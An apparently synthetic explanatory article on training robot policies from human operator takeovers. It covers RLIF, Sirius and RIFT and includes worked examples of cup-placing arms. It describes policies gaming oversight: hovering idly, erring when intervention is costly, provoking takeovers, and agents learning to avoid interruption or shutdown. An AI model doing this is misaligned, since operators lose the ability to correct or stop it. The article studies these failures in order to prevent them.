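# Robot policies that learn to avoid operator takeovers instead of doing the task well

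## How operator takeovers are used to train robots

Engineers train many robots under supervision. The robot attempts a task while a human operator watches and takes control when something looks wrong, which is called a takeover. For example, an arm is learning to place cups on a shelf. It started from a few human demonstrations, so it succeeds some of the time. On one attempt, it carries a cup towards the shelf too low. The operator uses a 3D mouse, a knob that steers the gripper in any direction, to lift the cup over the edge and set it down. Then the operator lets go and the arm carries on. The log now holds the camera images, the arm's commands, the operator's commands and the moment control passed from one to the other.

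*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used almost this set-up on a real seven-jointed arm that received ten commands a second. The operator took control by touching a mouse and returned it by letting go. Laboratories still work this way. For example, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used one arm and a similar mouse for human corrections. In other settings the operator has only an emergency stop, which halts the robot but doesn't show it a better action.

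Training on a log of operator takeovers can make a robot arm better at placing cups. It can also produce an arm that prompts fewer takeovers without placing cups any better. Which of these happens depends largely on how the training method uses the log.

### Policies, rewards and values

A policy is the learned rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. The cup arm's policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs a small movement, many times a second.

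Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what a person did in the same situations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits the policy to a fixed set of demonstrations. A small error carries the arm to a position that no demonstration covered, where the next error is likely to be larger. Luo and colleagues recount that the resulting shortfall in performance grows with the square of the task's length, but only linearly when experts supply actions for the situations the policy itself reaches. An operator who corrects the robot as it works provides this kind of data.

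Reinforcement learning needs no example actions. After each step the robot receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total over time. Later rewards count for slightly less: a reward *k* steps ahead is worth γ^k of its face value, where γ, the discount factor, lies just below 1. The value of a state *s* under a policy π is the total the robot can expect from there:

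V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the same sum for a robot that first takes action *a* and then follows π. Comparing Q across actions shows only which action is best as measured by the reward.

Someone has to write the reward, and this is often hard for physical tasks. For example, it is awkward to compute from camera images whether a cup stands safely on a shelf. Luo and colleagues had one arm unfold a piece of cloth, and they considered a programmed reward for this task very challenging to specify. Takeovers are attractive partly because they provide a training signal that nobody has to program.

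### Imitating the correction

The most direct way to use a takeover is to train the robot to copy what the operator did. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) builds on an earlier algorithm, DAgger, which collects an expert's actions in states the learner reaches and may switch control between the two at random, with weighted odds. People steer badly when control switches this way, because the machine seems to lag behind their inputs. HG-DAgger instead lets the operator take control when they judge the situation unsafe, keep it without interruption, and hand it back once the robot is safe again. Only the operator's actions during takeovers are added to the training data.

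Kelly and colleagues tried this on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. They trained the first policy on 10,000 demonstrated actions, then added up to 2,000 more in each of five further rounds. On the physical car, the operator took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. They warn in a footnote that the method does not suit domains where the human cannot quickly spot and react to unsafe situations. HG-DAgger shares this limit with every method that learns from takeovers, since they all rely on an operator who notices trouble in time.

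### Treating silence as approval

HG-DAgger discards the periods in which the robot works without a takeover, which make up most of the log once a policy is moderately competent. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argued in *Expert Intervention Learning* that these periods also carry information, because an operator who leaves the robot alone has implicitly judged its behaviour good enough.

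Their method turns that idea into constraints on a learned cost function, in which lower is better:

- For steps in a silent stretch, the cost must lie at or below a threshold *B*.
- For the last steps before a takeover, it must lie above *B*.
- During the takeover, the operator's action must cost less than any alternative.

The policy then picks the action with the lowest penalty in each state. On a one-tenth-scale car learning a sharp right turn, Spencer and colleagues labelled the 15 steps before each takeover as bad. HG-DAgger needed fewer operator samples to reach collision-free driving, 223 against 311, but its final driving was jerky and weaving, which they attributed to a dataset made up largely of recoveries. Their own method drove more smoothly. The test covered only one small car on one corner, but the explanation is plausible, because a policy trained mostly on recoveries gets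 few examples of ordinary driving.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that trains by imitation but weights the data. Sirius sorts every step into one of four classes: demonstration, takeover, the run-up to a takeover, and ordinary robot operation. Each step in class *c* gets the weight P\*(c)/P(c), the class's target share of the data divided by its actual share. Takeovers should make up half of the training data, so if they fill a tenth of the log, each takeover step counts five times. The run-up gets weight zero. Liu and colleagues set its length at 15 steps because their operator took about two seconds to react. Demonstrations keep their original share, and ordinary robot operation fills the remainder, so the policy also imitates its own uninterrupted behaviour.

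Removing any one of these special weights made the policy worse. In a side experiment with limited storage, Liu and colleagues compared five rules for deciding which data to delete. Only deleting the attempts with the fewest takeovers first worked as well as keeping everything, so long stretches without takeovers were apparently the most expendable part of the log. However, each task had a single operator, and Liu and colleagues note that this person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance for risk may have affected the results.

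### Penalising the takeover

RLIF, short for Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback, drops the assumption that the operator's correction is worth copying and makes the takeover itself the reward signal. The algorithm begins with a policy, an operator and a dataset *D*, which may already hold a few demonstrations (five imperfect ones, on the real arm). It then repeats these steps:

1. Train the policy by reinforcement learning on everything in *D*.
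2. Run the policy on the robot, one time step *t* after another, while the operator watches.
3. If the operator takes over at step *t*, go back to the transition just before it: the state s₍t−1₎, the action a₍t−1₎ and the resulting state s₍t₎. Give that transition a reward of −1 and store it.
4. If the operator does not take over at *t*, give the same transition a reward of 0 and store it.
5. At the end of the round, add the new data to *D* and return to the first step.

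So the robot's last action before the operator stepped in receives the −1, and putting a cup on the shelf earns no reward at any step. The operator may keep control for a few steps, which also go into *D*. The learning algorithm is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from actions another controller chose. It treats the operator's actions as more experience, without assuming they are right.

A penalty on one step still affects earlier steps through the value function. Luo and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Suppose a bad grip on a cup always leads to a takeover twenty steps later, or two seconds at ten commands a second. The expected penalty for the bad grip is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of the takeover penalty. Most of the penalty therefore reaches the actual mistake, provided the data contain enough cases to connect bad grips with takeovers.

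With little data, the penalty for a takeover can discourage the wrong action. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, point out that people react late, so the robot's action at the moment of takeover may already have been correctly steering the car out of danger. In their driving simulator, a constant penalty did worse than one that grew with the difference between the robot's action and the operator's.

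The argument for RLIF is that people can usually notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained to imitate the driver learns to brake at the last moment, while a car penalized for the takeover can learn to avoid such situations altogether. Similarly, the cup operator has to steer a gripper with a knob, which is clumsy. An arm that imitates the operator would copy the clumsiness, but one that learns from the penalty could in principle end up placing cups better than the operator can. Luo and colleagues support this with a bound on performance and with good results in simulation and on a real arm.

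Later evidence supports the premise about corrections. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, yielding about 200,000 transitions. The corrections scored worse than both a well-trained reference policy and human demonstrations of the same tasks.

RLIF does not require good corrections, but it does assume that operators are more likely to take over the worse the policy is doing.

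### "No takeover" as a proxy objective

The highest reward RLIF can give is 0. An arm that shelves every cup perfectly earns 0 at every step, and so does an arm that hovers above the table, for as long as the operator lets it hover. The two earn different rewards only if the operator's takeover rule, meaning how the operator decides when to step in, leads the operator to interrupt one more than the other.

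"No takeover" is therefore a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that training optimises in place of good work. Under Goodhart's law, which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) traces to the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975, a measure that is optimised hard tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. In the usual account, the proxy and true performance rise together at first, then true performance falls while the proxy keeps rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the effect is robust across a wide range of environments. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) offers a reason. Early in training, a high proxy score goes with real quality, but strong optimisation pushes a system towards behaviour that was rare when the evaluator was developed, where the proxy no longer tracks quality.

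*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, the behaviour that designers have in mind when they choose a measure. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together under ordinary human driving. When reinforcement learning optimised speed alone, the correlation no longer held and commutes became worse than under the base policy.

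RLIF's condition on timing is a correlation of the same sort. While the cup arm is still bumping into the shelf, takeovers closely follow faults, so the proxy is a good one, but the correlation may not hold for behaviour the arm has not yet tried. Takeover avoidance is behaviour that lowers the number of takeovers without a matching gain in the task. It is also a wider category than reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, which requires the policy to do worse than its base policy. An arm that halves its takeovers while placing as many cups as before does not meet that definition, yet the takeover count would make it look much improved.

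### Four ways the proxy can fail

A policy can avoid takeovers by avoiding the task, for example by making the arm hover or move so cautiously that nothing can go wrong. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor intervenes when it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid intervention by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and a policy trained with RLIF learned to stay away. In data from Teegavarapu and colleagues, human operators tended to take over after progress stalled or dropped, whereas earlier models had assumed that operators react to single bad actions. Such operators would probably interrupt a hovering arm, but a supervisor who presses the emergency stop only in case of danger would not.

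A robot can make a mistake that the operator doesn't notice, such as setting a cup down hard enough to chip the rim on the side facing away from the operator. RLIF gives that step a reward of 0, the same as a perfect placement. Methods that treat the absence of a takeover as approval can do worse, because they label the step acceptable, and Sirius then trains the policy to imitate it. HG-DAgger discards the step, so it neither reinforces nor corrects the mistake.

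A policy can avoid takeovers by making its errors when taking over is hard. The operator may see the problem and still not act, because there is too little time or because stepping in takes too much effort. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models the probability of a takeover as Φ(g − c), where *g* is how much better the operator's own action would be than the one the operator expects from the robot, *c* is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *g* = 1 and *c* = 0, the probability is 84 percent. If *c* rises to 2, it drops to 16 percent, although the robot's error is the same size. A policy penalized for takeovers could therefore cut its penalty by about four fifths by making the same errors when takeover is harder, for instance by releasing the cup roughly when the operator has no time left to respond. The formula is a model of how people decide, and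 the numbers here only illustrate it.

A policy can also learn to provoke takeovers if training assigns high value to the states or actions that lead to them. Li and colleagues train a driving policy on a value function that scores the operator's actions above the robot's. The function estimates value for the robot and human driving together, so a state from which the human will rescue the car can receive a high value. Without a penalty for takeovers, they write, the policy may learn to drive off the road whenever it is near the edge, forcing the human to take over. They therefore penalize the first step of each takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues add a reward bonus on takeover steps to steer the robot's exploration towards what the operator did. With a single value function, the bonus would spread back to earlier steps and reinforce the actions that triggered the takeover. They therefore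 train two value functions and keep the bonus out of the one that carries value back to earlier steps.

A penalty on takeovers thus works against provoking them, and the same penalty creates the pressure towards the other three outcomes.

None of the four requires the robot to intend anything, or even to represent the operator. Training makes actions more frequent when higher reward follows them. If reaching for the shelf sometimes ends in a reward of −1 and hovering never does, hovering becomes more common. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), summing up earlier work on proxies, attributes the gap between measure and goal to the proxy itself, not to the intent of whatever optimises it. Li and colleagues write that an agent may learn to "deliberately abuse" human intervention, but the mechanism they describe requires only a value function that credits the robot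 with the human's driving.

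## Why a policy that is never stopped may still fail at its task

Suppose that on each attempt the cup arm either places the cup carefully, places it roughly, or hovers above the table until time runs out. The operator takes over in 5% of careful attempts and 40% of rough ones, but never when the arm hovers, because hovering breaks nothing. If each takeover gives a reward of −1 and we ignore discounting for now, the expected return of each behaviour is the negative of its takeover rate.

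| Behaviour | Return if the operator ignores hovering | Return if the operator stops 30% of hovering attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Careful placing | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Rough placing | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Hovering | 0 | −0.30 |

If the operator doesn't take over when the robot hovers, the policy gets the most reward for hovering. The takeover signal still ranks careful placing above rough placing, as the operator intended, but it wrongly ranks hovering above careful placing, a comparison the operator never meant to make.

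If the operator also takes over in 30% of hovering attempts, careful placing becomes the best choice. The operator only has to interrupt a larger share of hovering attempts than of careful ones, which here means more than 5%. But if a nervous operator interrupts 35% of careful attempts and 30% of hovering attempts, hovering becomes the best choice again.

In the right-hand column, hovering (−0.30) still beats rough placing (−0.40). An arm that starts from a handful of demonstrations may place most cups roughly, and its easiest improvement is then to hover instead. Whether training gets past hovering depends on how often the arm happens to try careful placing.

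### Late takeovers cost less

Operators who react to stalled progress, like those Teegavarapu and colleagues observed, need time to decide that an arm is stuck. Lin and colleagues concluded that slow, unproductive exploration is a bigger problem in real-world training than catastrophic failure, so this delay matters. Yet discounting shrinks the penalty for a takeover the later it comes. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for a takeover 200 steps away, or twenty seconds for an arm that takes ten commands a second, is multiplied by 0.99²⁰⁰, which is about 0.13.

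Put this into the example. The operator interrupts 30% of hovering attempts, but only after 200 steps, so hovering costs 0.30 × 0.13, or about 0.04. If takeovers on careful attempts come almost at once, careful placing costs 0.05. Hovering wins again, although the operator interrupts it six times as often. In general, hovering loses to careful placing only if

p_h · γ^(t_h) > p_c · γ^(t_c)

where p_h and p_c are the chances of a takeover when the arm hovers and when it works carefully, and t_h and t_c are the number of steps before the takeover comes. Even an operator who always interrupts a hovering arm in the end would have to do so within about 298 steps, or thirty seconds.

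The number of commands per second also affects how much a late takeover counts against the policy. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) gives the rule of thumb that a learner takes account of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, which last ten seconds at ten commands a second but only two seconds at fifty. If an engineer speeds up the controller without changing γ, late takeovers therefore count even less. The paper recommends adjusting γ to the length of the step, which here means raising it to about 0.998 at fifty commands a second.

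Short attempts limit the effect. Luo and colleagues capped attempts on their real arm at 50 steps, or five seconds, so a takeover at the very end still carried a penalty of about 0.6. But an operator who took longer than five seconds to lose patience would not have interrupted a hovering arm.

### Takeovers as a slope on a solid

Pronovost and colleagues turned this kind of arithmetic into a general analysis. They describe a policy by how the robot spends its time. Take every combination of a state *s* and an action *a*, and write next to it the share of time the robot spends taking that action in that state, with later steps counting for less:

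d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

This is the policy's state-action visitation distribution. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. For an arm with camera input, the list would be too long to write down, so the distribution is useful for reasoning but not for computing. For the simplified cup arm, it has three entries, for example 70% careful placing, 20% rough placing and 10% hovering.

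The takeover rule also becomes a list. For each state and action, φ(s, a) is the probability that the operator takes over. The takeover rate is then the average of φ, weighted by how the robot spends its time:

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

For the mixed arm above, and an operator who ignores hovering, the takeover rate is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0, or 11.5%. This rate is linear in the shares of time the arm spends on each behavior, so moving a tenth of its time from rough placing to hovering always lowers the rate by 4 percentage points. Expected task reward is linear in the same shares. Avoiding takeovers therefore improves task performance only to the extent that the shifts in time that lower the takeover rate also raise expected reward.

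That shape is the set of all visitation distributions the robot could produce. It is a polytope, which means it has flat sides and sharp corners. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains that the corners come from policies with no randomness, and that every other policy is a mixture of these. For the cup arm, the polytope is a triangle with "always careful", "always rough" and "always hover" at its corners.

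The policies with the lowest takeover rate make up a corner, an edge or a whole side of the polytope. Pronovost and colleagues call this the minimal-intervention face. With takeover rates of 5%, 40% and 0% at the triangle's corners, it is the hovering corner. If careful placing also drew no takeovers, it would be the whole edge between careful placing and hovering. Every mixture along that edge has a takeover rate of zero, but the share of cups that reach the shelf ranges from none to all.

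In longer tasks, an action can draw no takeover itself and still be one that no policy on the face would take. For example, a bad grip may look harmless but lead to a state in which every continuation ends in a takeover. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, where some policy avoids takeovers altogether, the policies on the face are exactly those that stick to a permitted set of actions in each state. The permitted set leaves out the bad grip. So takeovers reduce the original task to one with fewer actions, and they give no guidance on how to choose among those actions.

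### Informativeness

How much this matters depends on how different the remaining policies are. Pronovost and colleagues take two policies on the face, measure how far apart they are in true task reward, and look for the largest such gap:

sup ⟨d − d′, r\*⟩, over all d and d′ on the face

Here r\* is the true task reward, which the training method doesn't have. The operator is informative if the gap is small, because any policy that minimises takeovers then does the task about equally well. When the gap is large, two policies that never trigger a takeover can differ greatly in how well they do the task.

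At one extreme, the operator knows the best policy and takes over whenever the robot does anything else. Only the best policy is then never stopped, so minimising takeovers solves the task. At the other extreme, the operator takes over only for one bad action in one state, such as when the arm is about to open its gripper over the floor. Almost every policy that avoids this mistake is then never stopped, including many useless ones.

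A small gap isn't enough on its own, though. In the first column of the cup example, only hovering minimises takeovers, so the face is a single point and the gap is zero. By this measure the operator is perfectly informative, even though the arm places no cups. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the gap is at most ε, every policy on the face comes within ε of the best policy on the face, which is not necessarily the best policy overall. For the absence of takeovers to guarantee good work, the face must also contain a good policy. In practice, this requires an operator who interrupts good work no more than anything else.

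Even if an operator interrupts every departure from the best policy, training is safe only if it runs to the end. An arm that strays harmlessly on ten steps is interrupted more often than an arm that strays once and drops the cup. Full training would correct both, but training that stops halfway could produce the arm that drops the cup. Avoiding interruptions and doing the task well are therefore a hackable pair of rewards, meaning that some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that, over all stationary policies (those that depend only on the current state), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one gives every policy the same value.

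The theorem also covers any small neighbourhood of policies, so it still applies when the robot is kept close to a known policy. Choosing from a short list of policies can get around it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, with a correction, a companion theorem that under a mild condition, a finite set of policies always has a useful proxy that is not hackable. For example, an engineer choosing between one careful policy and one rough policy can safely pick the one with fewer takeovers. That method is no longer safe when training is free to find a policy that hovers.

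### Choosing among policies that draw no takeovers

When many policies minimise takeovers, something else in the training method determines which one the robot learns. RLIF's learning algorithm keeps the robot exploring by adding a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. Pronovost and colleagues ask what such a bonus does once takeovers have ruled out all the behaviour they can.

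They add a second term, weighted by ω, to the takeover rate and let ω shrink towards zero. The solution moves to the face, where the takeover rate is constant, so the second term alone determines where on the face it lands. Suppose this term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy π_q, which is the average of log π(a|s) − log π_q(a|s) over the actions the robot takes. Minimising the log π part is the same as maximising entropy, and minimising the −log π_q part penalises actions that the reference policy seldom takes. Their main theorem is that the robot behaves as if it were doing ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, restricted to the permitted actions, with a reward of log π_q(a|s) at each step.

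An entropy bonus alone corresponds to a reference policy that picks every action equally often. Every action then has the same log-probability, which is equivalent to a reward of zero. When the reference is the prior policy π₀, the reward is the log-probability of the action under π₀.

Suppose the cup arm draws no takeovers when it places carefully or hovers, and the prior policy places carefully 50% of the time, places roughly 40% of the time and hovers 10% of the time. With entropy alone, the arm chooses careful placing and hovering equally often. With the prior policy as reference, careful placing earns log 0.5, or −0.69, and hovering earns log 0.1, or −2.30, so the arm places carefully five times out of six. If success needed ten such choices in a row, the arm's chance of success would be 1 in 1,024 with entropy alone and about 1 in 6 with the prior policy as reference. An arm that always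 takes its most probable action would succeed every time with the prior policy as reference, but with entropy alone careful placing and hovering would be tied for most probable.

RIFT, short for Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, is the method that Pronovost and colleagues derive from this. It maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ( −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)) ) ]

which is the takeover penalty plus a charge for departing from the prior policy. It keeps RLIF's rewards but learns a correction on top of the prior policy, and it does not need to know what reward, if any, produced that policy. One detail of the bookkeeping turned out to matter. If the algorithm records an emergency stop as the true end of the task, the stop also cuts off all later reward, and this acts as a second penalty. In one run they set the takeover penalty to zero and kept this way of recording stops, and the policy still learned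 to avoid takeovers while its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore counts the value of the state after the stop, as though the task could have continued.

The prior policy helps only as far as it contains information about the task. One trained purely to avoid takeovers adds none, and Pronovost and colleagues confirmed in simulation that RIFT then brings no real gain. They also show that the loss is at most 2ε + log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, if the substitute reward lies within ε of the true reward for every permitted action. This bound is weak because, if task reward lies between 0 and 1 per step, no policy can lose more than 1 on their scale, while log|A| is 1.1 with only three actions. The log|A| term disappears if the comparison is with a task that also rewards entropy.

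No tie-breaking rule can work for every task. Suppose a rule picks one visitation distribution from a face that contains at least two. Any other distribution on the face differs from it in how often the robot takes some action in some state. A task can reward or penalise that action, whichever makes the other distribution do better. For example, a rule that prefers careful placing to hovering would be wrong if the job were to hold the cup still in front of a camera, yet the log of takeovers could be the same as for a job that requires placing the cup. The theorem rules out only a rule that is right for all conceivable tasks, so a prior policy learned from demonstrations of the task at hand may still be a very good guide.

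### When careful work also draws takeovers

RIFT is guaranteed to have a takeover rate no higher than the prior policy's, and strictly lower unless the prior policy already minimises takeovers. An entropy bonus has no such guarantee, since too much randomness can make takeovers more frequent. Pronovost and colleagues describe RIFT's guarantee as provable improvement over the prior policy, but it covers only the takeover rate, which is a proxy for task performance, so the policy may not improve at the task itself.

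In the original cup example, the operator takes over in 5% of careful attempts and 40% of rough ones, and never when the robot hovers. For a single choice like this, the exact solution to the RIFT objective gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a) · exp(−φ(a)/ω). We keep the same prior policy as before and assume that every attempt at placing the cup succeeds unless the operator takes over.

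| Weight on the prior policy (ω) | Careful | Rough | Hovering | Takeovers | Cups placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy, before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 18.5% | 71.5% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 7.6% | 74.0% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 2% | 24% | 4.4% | 71.2% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 0% | 97% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Takeovers fall with each row of the table, while the number of cups placed rises slightly, returns to its starting level, and then drops sharply. At ω = 0.1, takeovers are down by three quarters but the arm places no more cups than before, a clear example of a policy learning to avoid takeovers without getting better at the task.

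*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains such turns geometrically. At some point training reaches a side of the polytope and has to continue along it, where the proxy may improve while performance on the task gets worse. The arm reaches this turn when it has little rough placing left to remove, because it can then reduce takeovers much further only by hovering instead of placing carefully. The turn appeared in 19.3% of the paper's experiments on small artificial tasks.

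So a small ω is safe when operators don't interrupt good work, but it can be harmful when they do. Pronovost and colleagues report that in simulation, values of ω across a tenfold to hundredfold range worked almost equally well, but their simulated supervisors rarely interrupted expert behaviour. Before relying on that range with human operators, somebody would have to measure how often they interrupt good work.

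### RLIF's performance bound

Luo and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about penalising takeovers, from a stronger assumption about the operator. They prove that the learned policy's shortfall in true value satisfies

V\*(μ) − V^π̃(μ) ≤ min{ V\*(μ) − V^ref(μ), V\*(μ) − V^exp(μ) } + δε/(1 − γ)

with these terms:

- μ is the distribution of starting states, V\*(μ) is the value of the best possible policy from there, and V^π̃(μ) is the value of π̃, the policy that does best on RLIF's own reward.
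- V^exp is the value of the operator's own way of steering.
- V^ref is the value of the reference policy by which the operator judges the robot. It can be much better than V^exp, since judging is easier than steering.
- δ is the margin by which an action must fall short before the operator objects.
- ε is how often the learned policy's action differs from the operator's or from the reference policy's, whichever is more often.

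The operator in this model compares the robot's action with their own, using the Q-function of the reference policy. If the robot's action is worse by more than δ, the operator takes over with probability β. Otherwise, they take over with probability 1 − β. The proof assumes that β is above one half and that the operator would not object to their own way of steering. Most of the simulations used β values near 0.95.

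The argument then takes four steps:

1. Unacceptable actions draw takeovers more often than acceptable ones, so the policy with the fewest takeovers always stays within δ of the operator's standard.
2. Where its action matches that standard it loses nothing, and where it differs it loses at most δ. The average loss per step is at most δε.
3. Summed over time with discounting, this comes to δε(1 + γ + γ² + …), or δε/(1 − γ).
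4. To this one adds whatever the better of the operator's two policies itself lacks compared with the best possible policy.

If δ is small and the operator is a good judge, the learned policy must be good. The quality of the judgment also matters in practice. In a simulated walking task with a poor operator, on a scale where the reference expert scores 100, RLIF scored about 103 when the value function used for judging came from an excellent policy, and about 34 when it came from a very weak one.

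Luo and colleagues also conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, because DAgger's bound includes only the operator's steering and not their judgment. This does not quite follow. Both bounds are upper limits on the loss, so the method with the lower bound can still have the higher loss. RLIF's bound can also be the higher of the two, since its ε is the larger of two disagreement rates and DAgger's bound uses only one of them.

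The bound is less useful against hovering. Suppose a cup on the shelf is worth 1, nothing else has any value, and the reference policy would finish in *k* steps. The current state is worth γᵏ. If the arm hovers for one step before the reference policy takes over, the cup arrives one step late and the value is γ^(k+1). The shortfall is γᵏ(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 is never more than 0.01, so an operator with a margin of δ = 0.01 has no reason to intervene. The same comparison applies at every step for as long as the arm hovers. Dropping the cup, by contrast, loses its whole value in one step, which exceeds any reasonable margin.

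The theorem still holds in this case. An arm that always hovers disagrees with the operator on every step, so ε = 1 and the second term is 0.01 × 1/0.01 = 1. This equals the entire value of the cup, so an arm that never places a cup still satisfies the bound.

Faster control makes the problem worse if the margin stays fixed. Tallec and colleagues prove that the difference between two actions shrinks in proportion to the length of a time step, because an action held so briefly has little effect. At fifty commands a second, with γ adjusted to 0.998, a step of hovering loses at most 0.002. A smoother model of the operator doesn't fix this. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, with an effort cost of 1, the chance of a takeover is 16.1% on a step of hovering that loses 0.01 and 15.9% on a faultless step, so a learner would need a lot of data to detect the difference.

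The simulated operators of Luo and colleagues used a relative margin. They took over when an action kept less than about 97% of the value of the operator's own action. On a task that gives a reward only at the end, a step of hovering keeps 99%, so it would not trigger a takeover. RLIF still did well in those simulations, so training does not always find the idle behaviour that a takeover rule allows. This may be partly because training began with between 10 and 50 expert demonstrations per simulated task, and every step in them was given a reward of 0, the highest RLIF can give. The demonstrations could then have worked somewhat like a prior policy, although the bound does not account for them.

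### Which result fits which operator

The two analyses are compatible. If the reference policy is the best one and δ shrinks towards zero, the operator of Luo and colleagues becomes the fully informative operator of Pronovost and colleagues, who objects to every inferior action. As δ grows, more policies draw no objection. Luo and colleagues prove this in an appendix, although in the lemma as printed the set of such policies shrinks. The bound therefore describes operators at the informative end of the range, and the geometric analysis describes the rest.

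RLIF's bound is useful when the operator judges well and is equally strict in every part of the task, provided the faults that matter are sudden or δ is well below the value lost in a single wasted step. The bound doesn't hold for a supervisor who presses the emergency stop only in case of danger, because its assumption fails. The simulated lunar lander that stayed in the air had this kind of supervisor. The geometric analysis still applies in such cases and gives a wide face.

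The geometric results assume that the takeover rule is fixed and depends only on the current state and action, but people react to what happened over the last several seconds and may come to trust a robot over time. Adding recent history to the state accounts for the reaction to stalling but makes the polytope much larger. A slow change in trust is harder to include. The theorem about the log of the prior policy also requires that some policy draw no takeovers. For the cup arm, hovering is such a policy as long as the operator ignores it. Once the operator stops 30% of hovering attempts, every behaviour draws some takeovers and the theorem no longer strictly applies, although the arm is then much easier to train well.

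When many policies tie for the best score, neither analysis determines which one training will reach. With RLIF, the outcome depends on the starting data, chance during exploration and the details of the algorithm. Pronovost and colleagues saw RLIF produce noticeably different lander policies from one run to the next under the same supervisor.

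## Which learning methods give a robot a reason to avoid being stopped

RLIF penalizes every takeover, so a robot trained with it has an obvious reason to avoid them. But a robot can also learn to avoid takeovers when its reward covers only the task and includes no penalty for takeovers. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

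Orseau and Armstrong want a robot that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, their word for a takeover. They call a learning method safely interruptible if the policy it learns approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the robot again, no matter how often people interrupt it. For example, if going outside would be best without interruptions, a warehouse robot trained this way would keep going outside even if its owner carried it back in whenever it rained.

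They model an interruption as a temporary change of policy. In state *s*, the robot's actions follow

θₜ · I(s) · π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θₜ · I(s)) · π(a|s)

where I(s) is 1 if the operator calls for an interruption and 0 if not, π_INT is what the robot does when interrupted, such as backing away, and θₜ is the probability that the robot obeys the call. The proofs need θₜ to start below 1 and rise towards it, because a robot that someone stops every time it nears the shelf never finds out what placing a cup is worth. One schedule that works is θₜ = 1 − c/log t. With *c* = 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million steps, or 28 hours at ten commands a second, which few safety engineers would accept. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such schedules are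 slow because they allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. Real operators leave the robot alone most of the time, so it can usually explore enough while obeying every command.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether a method is safely interruptible can depend on a single term. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that estimate the Q-function. After each step, both move the estimate towards a target:

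- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taking the best action a′ available in the next state s′
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot actually executes next

Suppose the cup arm earns 1 for putting a cup on a high shelf and 0.6 for putting it in a tray. The operator stops half of the shelf attempts when the arm is in front of the shelf, and a stopped attempt earns 0. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning gives moving to the shelf a value of 1, because it counts only the best action available there, which is placing the cup. It learns from the stops that halting there is worth 0, but this doesn't lower the value of moving to the shelf. Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken, including the halts, so it gives the same move a value of 0.5 and the arm learns to use the tray.

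Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in finite tasks where the robot can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. Sarsa is not, but it can be made so with a small change to its update, which then uses a next action a′ drawn from the robot's own policy even when the operator has overridden that policy. They prove a similar result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, which counters the worry that a sufficiently capable learner must resist being switched off. They left open whether methods that search over policies directly can be made safely interruptible as easily.

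### The off-switch gridworld

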